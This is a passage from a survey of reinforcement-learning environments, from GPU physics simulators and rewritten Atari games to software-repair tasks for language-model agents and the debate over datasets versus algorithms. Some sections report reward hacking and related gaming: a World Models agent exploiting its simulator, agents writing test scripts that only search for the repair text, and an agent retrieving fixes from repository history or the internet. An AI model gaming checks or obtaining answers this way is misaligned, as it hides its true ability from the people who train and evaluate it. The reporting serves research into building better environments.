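Each robot therefore went through 12 minutes of experience in just under 20 minutes of training. Including the time for learning, each simulation ran slower than real time, so all the speedup came from running thousands of them in parallel.

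### Why more copies eventually stop helping

A simulator must compute the steps within an episode in order, because the next position of a leg depends on its current one. Running extra copies of the simulation produces more episodes but does not finish any one episode sooner. If a task's outcome takes an hour of simulated time to appear, 10,000 copies would give 10,000 outcomes, but the first would arrive no earlier than with one copy.

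The learning method also limits the number of copies. The amount of data in each update is

batch size = number of robots × consecutive steps per robot

Rudin and colleagues used a batch of 98,304 steps. With 16,384 robots, each would contribute six steps, or 0.12 seconds of movement, which is too short to show whether a stride worked. They found that PPO performed poorly with fewer than about 25 consecutive steps per robot, and attributed this to generalised advantage estimation, which needs rewards from several steps. A larger batch allows more robots but makes each update slower. They got the best balance with 2,048 to 4,096 robots, well below what the chip could simulate.

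Short segments also exposed the fault in Gym's `done` flag, because a 20-second episode now spanned many updates and could reach its time limit partway through a segment. Rudin and colleagues changed the interface to report time limits separately, which raised the total reward by 10 to 20 percent.

Training time matters partly because researchers retrain policies so often. Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) point out in *MuJoCo Playground* that someone has to write a reward, train a policy, see what it does and then correct the reward. These rounds must happen one after another, so cutting each from ten hours to ten minutes can save weeks, though it doesn't help anyone decide what the robot should do.

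### Brax, the faster versions of MuJoCo, and Newton

Google researchers released Brax, a physics engine for the same purpose, in 2021. They wrote it in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for graphics processors and Google's tensor processing units. Like Isaac Gym, Brax reduces delay by running simulation and learning on one chip, according to *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024).

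Programming a graphics processor directly takes specialised skills. With JAX, a researcher writes the `step` function for one environment, and the library converts it into a function for a whole batch, as *Jaxnasium* (2026) explains. A cart-pole function that takes four numbers becomes one that takes a table with 4,096 rows of four numbers. The code has to suit this conversion. Because a rule such as "if the pole has fallen, start again" would require different steps for different copies of the environment, the converted program computes both the continued state and the fresh one for every copy, then selects the one that applies.

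DeepMind released MJX, a version of MuJoCo written in JAX, in 2023. MuJoCo Playground is a free collection of robot tasks built on MJX. Policies for most of its DeepMind Control Suite tasks train in under ten minutes on a single graphics processor. Training a policy to turn a cube, using 8,192 simulated hands, took 2,080 seconds on one RTX 4090, a consumer chip, and 670 seconds on eight H100s, which are data-centre chips. The eight H100s were only about three times as fast, but Zakka and colleagues had not adjusted the settings for them. On a physical hand, the policy completed a median of 3.5 rotations before it failed.

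Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, measured several versions of HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running body, on one RTX 5090. Gymnasium ran a single copy at 45,000 steps a second, Brax reached 160,000 with about 4,000 copies, and MJX reached 1.6 million with about 32,000. Brax and MJX ran different numbers of copies, so these figures do not rank them fairly.

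Contact remains difficult to simulate efficiently in MJX, which works best when its arrays keep the same size, because the number of contact points can change at every step. A hand may touch a cube at two points in one step and at nine in the next. MuJoCo Warp, a later version written in NVIDIA's Warp language, handles these changes better. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) gives this as the reason for using MuJoCo Warp to simulate a complete human body with muscles.

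In 2025, NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research announced Newton, an open-source engine that includes several methods for computing motion and contact. One of them is MuJoCo Warp. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, warns that a simulator's name therefore no longer identifies the physics behind a result. MuJoCo Warp also lacks some parts of the original MuJoCo, including one of its solvers and a routine that reduces slipping. The same review found only one set of published speeds clear enough to reuse, MuJoCo Playground's.

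### Rewriting Atari games

Dalton, Frosio and Garland (2019), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through GPU Atari Emulation*, moved the Atari emulator to a graphics processor. Their program, CuLE, assigns each console to one thread, and the chip runs threads in groups of 32 that share their instructions. This suits simulated robots, which all follow the same equations, but Atari consoles running the same game soon reach different points in its code. If two consoles in a group need different instructions, one has to wait. Speed was therefore highest just after the start, when all the games were alike, and fell by up to 30 percent as they diverged.

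When CuLE emulated 4,096 Atari consoles on a graphics processor, the median game ran at a total of 64,000 frames a second, while Gym peaked at 18,000 on the same machine's CPU. Each emulated console produced about 16 frames a second, roughly a quarter of the speed of the 1977 original. The CPU was faster with 128 consoles or fewer. An agent reached a score of 18 in Pong after 3.1 minutes of training with CuLE and 8.4 minutes with the best Gym configuration.

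Smaller experiments can instead use faster code on ordinary processors. In *CaiRL*, Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2022) rewrote simple Gym tasks in C++, partly because copying images back from a graphics processor can take more time than drawing them there saves.

CuLE kept the original game code, so adding a game took little extra work. But its results did not exactly match the standard emulator's, according to *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026), and its developers did not keep it up to date. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) report in *JAXtari* that they could not get it to run on current machines.

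JAXtari replaces the emulator with code written in JAX. Its developers, mostly at the Technical University of Darmstadt, rewrote each game's rules for movement, collisions, scoring and ending. They acknowledge that this takes far more labour than wrapping an emulator, and students in a practical course helped to write the games. In October 2026 the collection had more than 45 games, fewer than the 57 that researchers usually test on. Naddaf, using the emulator, had covered 54 games as a master's student.

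Language models helped with the checking. One compiled a specification of each game from manuals and online documentation. A second compared the new code with that specification, looking for missing rules and for code that no rule explained. People played the original and the copy side by side to settle doubtful cases. In Frostbite, for example, the player builds an igloo by jumping on ice floes and normally loses a block for reversing a floe's direction. The second model flagged code that waived this penalty once the igloo was complete, and a person confirmed that the original game does the same.

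JAXtari's 15 benchmark games run at a million steps a second or more on one A100, while the fastest emulator-based system reached at most 360,000 on two processors with 128 cores in total. Training from screen images for 100 million steps, twice as many as the 2015 DQN experiments used, took 32 minutes on average. At a million steps a second, running the games would take less than two of those minutes, so most of the remaining time is spent on the network.

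The copies are not exact, and small differences in timing or collisions can break a policy trained on the original. Delfosse and colleagues checked that agents learn at a similar pace and reach scores of similar size in the copies and the originals. The copies are also easy to alter. Agents trained on the normal versions usually did worse when the researchers changed the colours or rules, even when the change made the game easier.

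### Coding agents as translators

Karten and colleagues assigned the rewriting to a *coding agent*, a language model that writes and runs programs. Using Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, they produced five fast environments without writing any environment code by hand. People supplied the instructions and designed the tests.

The largest environment was a Pokémon battle simulator with over 100,000 lines of code. The original ran 681 steps a second during training, and the new version ran 15.2 million. A Game Boy emulator became only about 1.5 times faster because it has to reproduce the machine's instructions one after another. The fifth environment, a Pokémon card game, previously had no version that could be used for training, and the agent worked from rules collected on the web.

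Checking the new simulator was harder than writing it. When the agent could only compare whole episodes of HalfCheetah in the old and new simulators, it failed after 42 attempts. The comparisons showed that the movements differed but not why. One cause was a wrong sign in the Coriolis force. When the agent had separate tests for each part of the physics, it succeeded in five attempts.

Karten and colleagues conclude that all five environments are equivalent to their originals, but the evidence for HalfCheetah is weaker than for the others. Policies trained in the new version averaged 1,026 points there and 1,133 in MJX, a difference of 107, which exceeds the stated tolerance of 100. The scores also varied widely between runs. Karten and colleagues say that each environment previously took months of specialised engineering. Their method could remove much of that work if someone can write tests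 good enough to catch the mistakes.

### Procgen and XLand

A faster simulator produces more steps but not necessarily more varied ones, and an agent that sees the same levels millions of times can memorise them. In 2018, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI tested for this with CoinRun, a platform game in which a program builds each level from a number called a *seed*. The same seed always gives the same level, so they could train agents on one set of seeds and test them on others. Even after training on 16,000 levels, agents did noticeably better on those levels than on new ones.

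Procgen, released in December 2019, extended the test to 16 games. In most of them, agents trained on a few hundred levels did well on those levels and much worse on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In several games, adding levels also improved scores on the training levels, perhaps because the easier levels helped the agent learn the harder ones. Atari games usually have a short, fixed sequence of levels, so high scores on them had been little evidence that an agent could play new levels.

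Procgen varies the levels of games whose rules are fixed, while DeepMind's XLand (2021) also generates the rules. It places simulated players in a three-dimensional landscape of ramps and platforms and gives them goals such as bringing a purple sphere close to a yellow pyramid or staying out of an opponent's sight. The training program selects tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. By DeepMind's count, the final agents had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, and each had trained for 200 billion steps. They earned some reward on nearly all the generated test tasks. They could also take part in hide-and-seek and capture the flag, hand-designed games that the researchers had kept out of training.

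The 2023 version has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks and hides some of the rules from the agent. For example, two objects may turn into a third when they touch, and the agent must discover this by trial and error. DeepMind trained a network with a long memory to improve over several attempts at the same task. On new tasks, it improved within minutes, about as fast as human players, without any change to its weights.

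Both results test agents on new tasks, in worlds with the same physics, kinds of object and form of goal as the training worlds. An agent could still overfit to this one very large family of tasks, as Whiteson and colleagues had warned in 2009. Generated tasks have since become important for language models too.

### Worlds generated by neural networks

Procgen and XLand still depend on rules that people programmed. A learned simulator, or *world model*, is a neural network that predicts what comes next from recent observations and the agent's action.

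In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a world model on random play in a Doom task about dodging fireballs. They then trained an agent entirely inside the model and tested it in the actual game, where the score is the number of steps survived and 750 counts as success. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the model's predictions are.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the actual game |
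|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from ever firing. These movements did not work in the actual game, where the agent did no better than random play. Raising the temperature made the model more random and harder to exploit, and the agent then learned behavior that also worked in the game. Learned simulators thus have the same weakness that Todorov described in physics engines, and developers cannot fix a loophole in a learned simulator by editing a line of code.

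DeepMind's Genie models are meant to generate many different worlds instead of imitating one game. The first, from February 2024, learned from 30,000 hours of internet videos of two-dimensional platform games. The videos don't record which buttons the players pressed, so part of the network learned a set of eight actions and assigned one to each change between frames. A person could then use these actions to control a new scene, but the model produced only about one frame a second.

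In December 2024, DeepMind's Genie 2 generated three-dimensional worlds that stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most of DeepMind's examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. In August 2025, Genie 3 ran at 24 frames a second and stayed consistent for a few minutes. If a player turned away from something, the model could reproduce it about a minute later. DeepMind has published few details of the training data for either version. When it opened Genie 3 to some paying subscribers in January 2026, it limited each session to 60 seconds.

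These models are slower than the simulators above. At 24 frames a second, one copy of Genie 3 would need about 71 days to produce the 147 million steps that ANYmal's training used. They also generate images but not rewards. When DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent practised in Genie worlds in late 2025, the language model Gemini proposed the tasks and estimated the reward. DeepMind reported that the agent improved in those worlds, but improvement there is weaker evidence than a test in an independent game or on a robot.

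In September 2025, Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented Dreamer 4, which learned a model of Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then trained an agent inside it. In the actual game, the agent obtained an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of attempts and went on to obtain diamonds, which takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, in 0.7 percent. The agent never practised in Minecraft itself, but the model was learned from recordings of the game, so it copied an environment that already existed.

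For a physical robot there may be no such program to copy. In DayDreamer (2022), Hafner and colleagues at Berkeley used no conventional simulator. They had a four-legged robot learn a model from its own movements while they trained a policy inside that model. The robot started on its back and was walking after about an hour.

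## Environments for language-model agents

Language models learn most of what they know from text that people have written, which requires no environment. Developers then add reinforcement learning, which around 2023 they used mainly to make chatbots more helpful. A second network scored each reply by how much people would probably like it. According to Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, training for harder skills began with OpenAI's o1 model. It learned from mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check.

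In reinforcement learning for language-model agents, the policy is the language model and an episode is one attempt at a task. Depending on the task, the environment can range from almost nothing to a complete working computer.

### A mathematics problem and a software repair

DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, learned mathematics in a very simple environment. The model received a question and wrote out its reasoning and a final answer, which a short program compared with the correct one. Nothing outside the model changes while it writes, so the training set can be a file of questions and answers, which would not work for a game or a simulated robot. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version that skipped the usual training on worked examples, improved from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on a 2024 American school mathematics competition.

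DeepSeek's learning method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times. It then calculates the advantage A in the policy gradient formula by comparing the attempts with each other:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight attempts at a question earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

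Better starting models are a likely reason this result came in 2025, because a model that never finds a right answer has no successes to learn from. Public collections of checkable mathematics problems, such as GSM8K and MATH, date from 2021, so a lack of environments can't explain the timing.

Repairing software takes more preparation. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a task from pandas, a Python library for handling tables of data. Programmers could give pandas JSON data by typing it directly into their code. In an *issue*, a request on the project's public page, someone asked the developers to deprecate this, meaning that pandas should still accept the text but warn that a later version would not.

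The environment is a *container*, an isolated copy of a small computer system, which holds the pandas code from before the developers' change and the other software that code needs. The instruction is the text of the issue. The agent also needs tools. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, provides one for running commands and one for editing files. An episode there ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit of 100 turns or about 131,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

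The reward comes from tests that the agent cannot see. Some fail on the original code and pass with the developers' own change, so they check whether the agent has done what the issue asked. Others already passed on the original code and must still pass, so they check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

The simulator here is an ordinary operating system running ordinary software, and the tools are much the same for every project. Most of the work is installing the right versions of old software and making sure the tests measure the right thing.

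These environments are slow, but the model needs few episodes. Liu and colleagues ran 252 containers at once on the machine that trained their model, while OpenAI's Rerun needed some 50,000 simultaneous games of Dota 2. In each of Zhang and colleagues' training runs, the model made

80 updates × 16 tasks × 8 attempts = 10,240 attempts

which is about a twentieth of the games that Tesauro's self-taught backgammon network played. Their model could already solve roughly half of the tasks before this training began. Its earlier training on text had given it a start, much as recorded human games did for AlphaStar.

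### Prices and spending

AI companies also want agents that can use websites and office software, a goal OpenAI had pursued with Universe. Suppliers now build copies of real sites, such as a holiday rental service with made-up listings. They control the copy, so they can reset it and write a program that checks the agent's result. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, while a container with a code repository usually supports only one.

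| Item | Price or spending | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several people interviewed by Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Contract with a supplier | $300,000 to $500,000; often over $1 million a quarter | One researcher; one company founder |
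| Anthropic's spending over a year | Over $1 billion, under discussion | The Information, September 2025 |

All of these figures come from interviews, analysts or press reports rather than published accounts. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* also reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, the copies would cost several million dollars in total.

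The $1 billion is the least certain figure, because The Information reported only that Anthropic had discussed spending it. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. The two figures may cover different purchases or periods. Even $1 billion is well below what a leading laboratory spends on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026.

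Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) describes companies rushing to build these environments. Mechanize, a start-up reportedly working with Anthropic, offered engineers up to $500,000 a year. Surge, a data company with reported revenue of $1.2 billion, set up a unit to build environments.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that laboratories should pay for quality because training on a task costs more than the task itself. Its estimate assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

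64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per training run

Reusing the task in five runs brings the total computing cost to $2,400. But Mechanize sells such tasks, and its token count is a projection for the following year. Liu and colleagues trained on their full collection with eight attempts of at most 131,072 tokens each. With those numbers, the same formula gives less than $16 per run, or about $79 for five, so a $2,000 task would cost far more than the computing.

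Barber and Denain call creating tasks and environments a key bottleneck. Their interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Many of the interviewees sell environments and benefit if good ones seem scarce, but some work at the laboratories that buy them. One laboratory researcher complained of many useless, buggy copies of websites.

### Generating repair tasks automatically

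SWE-bench, a 2023 test of software repair, included 19,000 training tasks without containers in which an agent could run the code. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built containers for 2,438 other tasks from 11 Python projects. They installed the software for each task partly by hand, then ran the tests on the code before and after the developers' fix. This took them about 200 hours of work, or five minutes per finished task, and 10,000 hours of processor time.

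In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) first built one working container for each of 128 projects, then planted bugs in the current code. A language model rewrote functions badly or undid old changes, and a simpler program made edits such as deleting a condition. They kept a bug only if it broke at least one previously passing test. This produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's time. The money comes to less than 3 cents per task, but it covers written issues for only 10,000 of them. Writing issues for the other 40,000 at the same rate would have added about $1,000.

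Later projects gave most of the remaining work to agents. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one agent installs the software, another writes tests and a third writes the problem description. The resulting collection, Scale-SWE, has 100,000 tasks drawn from 6 million past code changes. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 programming languages. It started with about 580,000 candidates and kept 32,079, after discarding tasks whose test results varied between runs and issues that any of three language models judged unclear.

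The largest of these collections comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 807,693 tasks from over 52,000 projects. For each task, an agent writes a script that must fail on the old code and succeed on the repaired code. Some agents wrote scripts that searched the source files for the text of the repair and never ran the program. Claude Opus 4.5's scripts met the pass-and-fail condition in 85.0 percent of 320 test cases, but excluding scripts that only searched for text lowered the figure to 77.8 percent. Chen and colleagues therefore had another language model inspect each script while the agent was still working on it.

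At $200 to $2,000 each, that many tasks would have cost $160 million to $1.6 billion. Other developers have built large collections too. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a Chinese model, reports over 10,000 environments in nine languages. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) lists 50,000 environments built by its developer and several public collections, including SWE-Gym and SWE-smith.

Automatic construction still fails often, and *EnvAgent* (November 2026) describes it as a remaining bottleneck. On the paper's own test, its system built working containers for an average of 43.5 out of 54 projects, compared with 23.5 for the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that simple checks can accept a container that never runs the intended tests.

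### Gains from the same tasks with better training

The usual measure of progress is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks that people screened for fairness. Three of the projects report scores for the same model before and after training.

| Collection | Successful attempts used | Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (2024) | 491 | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion weights | 7.0% | 20.6% |
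| SWE-smith (2025) | 5,016 | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion weights | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Scale-SWE (2026) | 71,498 | Qwen3, 30 billion weights | 22.0% | 64.0% |

These gains all came from imitation learning, not reinforcement learning. Stronger models attempted the tasks, and the smaller model learned to imitate the attempts that passed the hidden tests. Pan and colleagues wrote that their computing budget, rather than the number of tasks, had limited them to 491 attempts.

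In the table, agents trained on more tasks score higher, but their starting models and teachers also differ. Zhao and colleagues repeated the training with all three collections, using the same starting model and the same teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2. Training on SWE-Gym gave a score of 54.8 percent, SWE-smith 54.6 and Scale-SWE 64.0. SWE-Gym, the small collection from 2024, was enough for 33 of the 42 points gained with Scale-SWE, and SWE-smith did no better with twenty times as many tasks. Scale-SWE's extra nine points suggest that new environments help, perhaps because its tasks come from 5,200 projects instead of 11.

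Liu and colleagues found something similar with reinforcement learning. They first trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, repeatedly on 160 tasks that it could already sometimes solve. With two public training programs, the success rate rose to about 70 percent and then became unstable. They stopped rewarding attempts with malformed commands, and used the same numerical rounding in the program that generates attempts and the one that updates the network. With these and other corrections, the model reached 96 percent.

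Training with the corrected program on 3,606 existing R2E-Gym tasks, which were left unchanged, raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4 to 62.0 percent. A later run on 7,500 carefully selected tasks reached 65.0 percent. On the first version of SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, both runs scored 38.3 percent, up from 25.0. Most of the improvement therefore came from training properly on tasks that were already available. These are mostly single runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

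### Tests that reward the wrong answer

The pandas issue called for a warning without specifying its wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence the pandas developers had written. In one group of eight training attempts, the model added a warning every time. Two attempts reproduced the developers' sentence and passed, while four failed only because their wording was different.

GRPO therefore makes the model less likely to write warnings that meet the request and more likely to write one particular sentence. Since the issue doesn't contain that sentence, the model can produce it only by guessing or by remembering the published pandas code.

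Zhang and colleagues looked for such faults throughout SWE-Gym. Two language models examined each test and wrote alternative repairs that followed the issue. The researchers counted a test as faulty only if it rejected one of these repairs. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55 percent) had at least one faulty test. Whether an alternative repair was reasonable was a matter of judgment. When two of the researchers checked 45 suspect requirements without seeing the verdicts, they agreed that 33 could not be inferred from the issue or the code.

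A common precaution is to drop tasks that the model never solves, assuming they are too hard. In a sample of the original tasks, 74 percent of the unsolved ones had a test that rejected correct repairs. But dropping unsolved tasks has little effect on what the model learns, since it learns nothing from a task when every attempt earns 0. Faults do more harm in tasks that the model sometimes solves, as in the pandas example, and those tasks stay in the training set.

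To measure the damage, Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model three times on 512 original tasks and three times on 512 checked tasks of similar difficulty.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 397 tasks | SWE-bench Pro, second version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with unsolved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Checked | 62.6% | 56.2% |

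Only training on the checked tasks improved the model's score on SWE-bench Pro. However, the scores of individual runs overlapped, and the tests used for scoring can contain the same kinds of faults. An OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail have tests that reject correct repairs.

Tests can also accept wrong repairs. Liu and colleagues had a language model write plausible but incorrect repairs for 17,861 tasks from three collections, including Scale-SWE. A wrong repair earned full reward on 5,351 of them, about 30%. They kept 7,500 tasks and rejected the rest for various reasons. Zhao and colleagues had reported that 94 of 100 tasks sampled from Scale-SWE were valid. Four doctoral students had reviewed those tasks by hand, and a reviewer can easily miss a gap in a test that becomes obvious when a wrong repair passes it.

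The two groups disagree about how much these loose tests matter. Liu and colleagues trained on the same 4,889 tasks with the original tests and with stricter ones. The model scored 59.1 percent after 200 updates with the stricter tests, but never exceeded 55.5 percent in 350 updates with the originals. Zhang and colleagues found no detectable gain from stricter tests, but they had changed only 143 of their 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong repairs. Liu and colleagues' larger change is a better check on whether stricter tests help, although they ran each version only once.

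A poorly prepared container can also expose the answer. The code repository's history may include the later fix, and an agent with internet access can download the fix. An agent using Qwen3.8-27B obtained the fix in one of these ways 19 times in 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro. It solved 65 percent of the tasks, compared with 50 percent when Liu and colleagues deleted the later history and blocked network access.

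Agents that run commands can also do damage outside their containers, and containing them now adds to the delay. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

### ARC-AGI-3

People still design some environments by hand. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. Humans can solve all of them. The best AI model at release scored 0.50 percent, according to the foundation's revised figures. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, the software the foundation uses to connect every model to the games.

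ARC-AGI-3 is a test, and no laboratory is known to have trained on its games. Its release therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though practice on other games may have helped. The interface made a large difference. Astra scored 99.9 percent when the foundation tested it on the same day through a second harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory.

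## Environment building and algorithm design compared

Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay for the website Edge, that AI breakthroughs are held up by a lack of data rather than a lack of new methods. He based this well-known claim on six breakthroughs, including DeepMind's Atari result. For each one, he counted how many years earlier its key algorithm had been published and its key dataset had become available.

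| Breakthrough | Key algorithm | Age in years | Key dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue's chess win over Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
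| Watson's *Jeopardy!* win, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and other sources | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's image recognition, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DQN on Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

The ratio of the averages is 6.8, which Wissner-Gross gives as "about six times". He inferred that data might have been the limiting factor and that useful algorithms often go unused after publication until suitable data is available. He thought that prioritizing datasets might speed up breakthroughs by an order of magnitude. The same argument applies to ALE, although it is a program rather than a dataset, because it supplied all the data DQN learned from.

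### How the gaps depend on the dates

The two-year Atari gap runs from ALE's journal paper in 2013 to the *Nature* paper in 2015. The gap would be five years if it started with Naddaf's 2010 thesis, or about six months if it started with the 2013 journal paper and ended with DeepMind's workshop paper that December. Depending on which dates are used, the average gap for all six datasets is between 2.4 and 3.2 years, so the overall pattern holds.

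A more serious problem is that Wissner-Gross dated algorithms and datasets by different rules. In five of the six cases, he described the successful algorithm as a "variant" of an older one and counted from the older one. For datasets, he counted from the version that the successful system used. Wikipedia, for example, opened ten years before Watson's win, but he counted Watson's documents as one year old because of a 2010 update. The Stella emulator was about 20 years old when the *Nature* paper appeared. If he had dated algorithms the way he dated datasets, GoogLeNet's network design would have been new in 2014 and DQN two years old in 2015. ImageNet and ALE would then have been older than the algorithms that succeeded on them.

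The best reply is that researchers needed the data to develop the successful variants. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2024) make this case in *How Small is Big Enough?* for CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images released in 2009. Graduate students did most of the labelling under Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, one of them Alex Krizhevsky. The images were small enough for researchers to try out network designs on a personal computer before moving to the much larger ImageNet. Krizhevsky developed his own network, AlexNet, this way.

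Souza and colleagues conclude that such models would not exist without the datasets. They base this on interviews, a survey and the citations of 28,393 papers. Citations show that people valued work done with CIFAR-10, but not whether another set of small images would have served as well. If the reply is right, someone still had to improve the old algorithms, and the dataset helped by making the experiments possible.

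### Failures, benchmarks and computing power

All six of Wissner-Gross's cases are breakthroughs, so they leave out failures such as Brood War, which had a working interface for eight years without producing a strong learning agent. These failures don't contradict his claim, which was only that data had limited the advances that did happen. But they weaken his forecast of faster breakthroughs, because the benefit of building datasets depends on how many of them produce no breakthrough.

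Short gaps could also arise without a shortage of data. Researchers report progress on the current benchmark and replace it once it becomes too easy. If they typically use a benchmark for five years, any breakthrough they measure on it will come within five years of its release, whatever had been holding the field back. For example, researchers could not have reported human-level play on 29 of 49 Atari games before there was a standard way to test programs on those games.

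Google's translation data has a gap of zero because the company gathered it in the year it used it. But Google could collect 1.8 trillion tokens only because the web had grown large enough to contain them, so the gap probably understates the wait for data.

Computing power rose throughout the same years. Epoch AI analysed about a hundred image-recognition models and attributed roughly 45 percent of the progress on ImageNet to more computing, 45 percent to better algorithms and 10 percent to more data. By its estimate, better algorithms had the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 25 months. These figures describe what raised scores once ImageNet existed and leave out the value of creating it, so they are weaker evidence against Wissner-Gross than they seem.

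Tasks differ in how much computing they need, so faster computers could help explain why one branch of AI advanced before another. TD-Gammon ran on one workstation, while OpenAI Five needed tens of thousands of processor cores, so rising computing power alone would have made backgammon feasible decades before Dota 2. This weakens one possible defence of his claim, which is that faster computers were available to every branch at once and so, unlike the arrival of data, can't explain the order of advances. Souza and colleagues, who emphasise datasets, also describe computing capacity as a bottleneck for deep learning until the 2010s.

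### Later versions of the claim

In 2025, Jack Morris extended the argument to language models in *There are no new ideas in AI*, an essay that Freethink reprinted. He lists four breakthroughs and matches each with a data source that researchers then used at scale for the first time.

| Breakthrough | New source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep image-recognition networks | ImageNet |
| Transformers and large language models | Text from the web |
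| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People's judgments of what makes a good reply |
| Reasoning models | Verifiers, programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer |

Morris argues that the underlying methods existed in the 1990s or earlier, and that other inventions could have replaced the ones that succeeded. He suggests that without the transformer, another kind of network might have learned as much from the web. As evidence, he cites a group that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model until it roughly matched a transformer trained on the same data.

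That example shows that two designs can reach the same level, but getting there took a year of work on the algorithm, with the transformer's result as a target. The dates also fit some of Morris's cases poorly. Compilers are decades older than reasoning models, and the web had been full of text for years before the transformer. He writes that transformers "unlocked" training on the internet, which implies that the data was available before the method. For human feedback he cites a 2022 paper, but Paul Christiano and colleagues had already trained agents from human preferences in 2017, on Atari games and simulated MuJoCo bodies. The method was first tested in environments that other people had built for other experiments.

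James Betker of OpenAI went further, writing in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that a model's behaviour depends on "your dataset, nothing else". This is plausible when many different networks learn from the same fixed collection of text, but it applies poorly to reinforcement learning, where the policy determines which data the agent gathers. In the experiments that introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), removing the limit on policy changes while keeping the same MuJoCo tasks was enough to make the average result worse than random play.

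### The cases side by side

The table below lists the simulator and the interface separately because different people usually built them, often many years apart. Blank cells mean no reliable figure or result is available.

| Case | Simulator and its age when the interface appeared | Interface | First landmark learning result | Who paid for the simulator | Known builders or labour for the interface | New in the algorithm |
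|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Tesauro's own program, new | Part of the program | TD-Gammon, 1991 | IBM | 1 person | Temporal-difference learning with a multi-layer network |
| Atari | Stella, about 15 years | 2010 | DQN, December 2013 | Volunteers | 1 student, part of two years | Experience replay with a deep convolutional network |
| Simulated bodies | MuJoCo, new | 2012, with the engine | TRPO, February 2015 | University of Washington | 3 developers, including the engine | A limit on each change in the policy |
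| Brood War | 11 years | 2009 | | Blizzard | | |
| StarCraft II | 7 years | August 2017 | AlphaStar, December 2018 | Blizzard | 25 authors | League training and UPGO |
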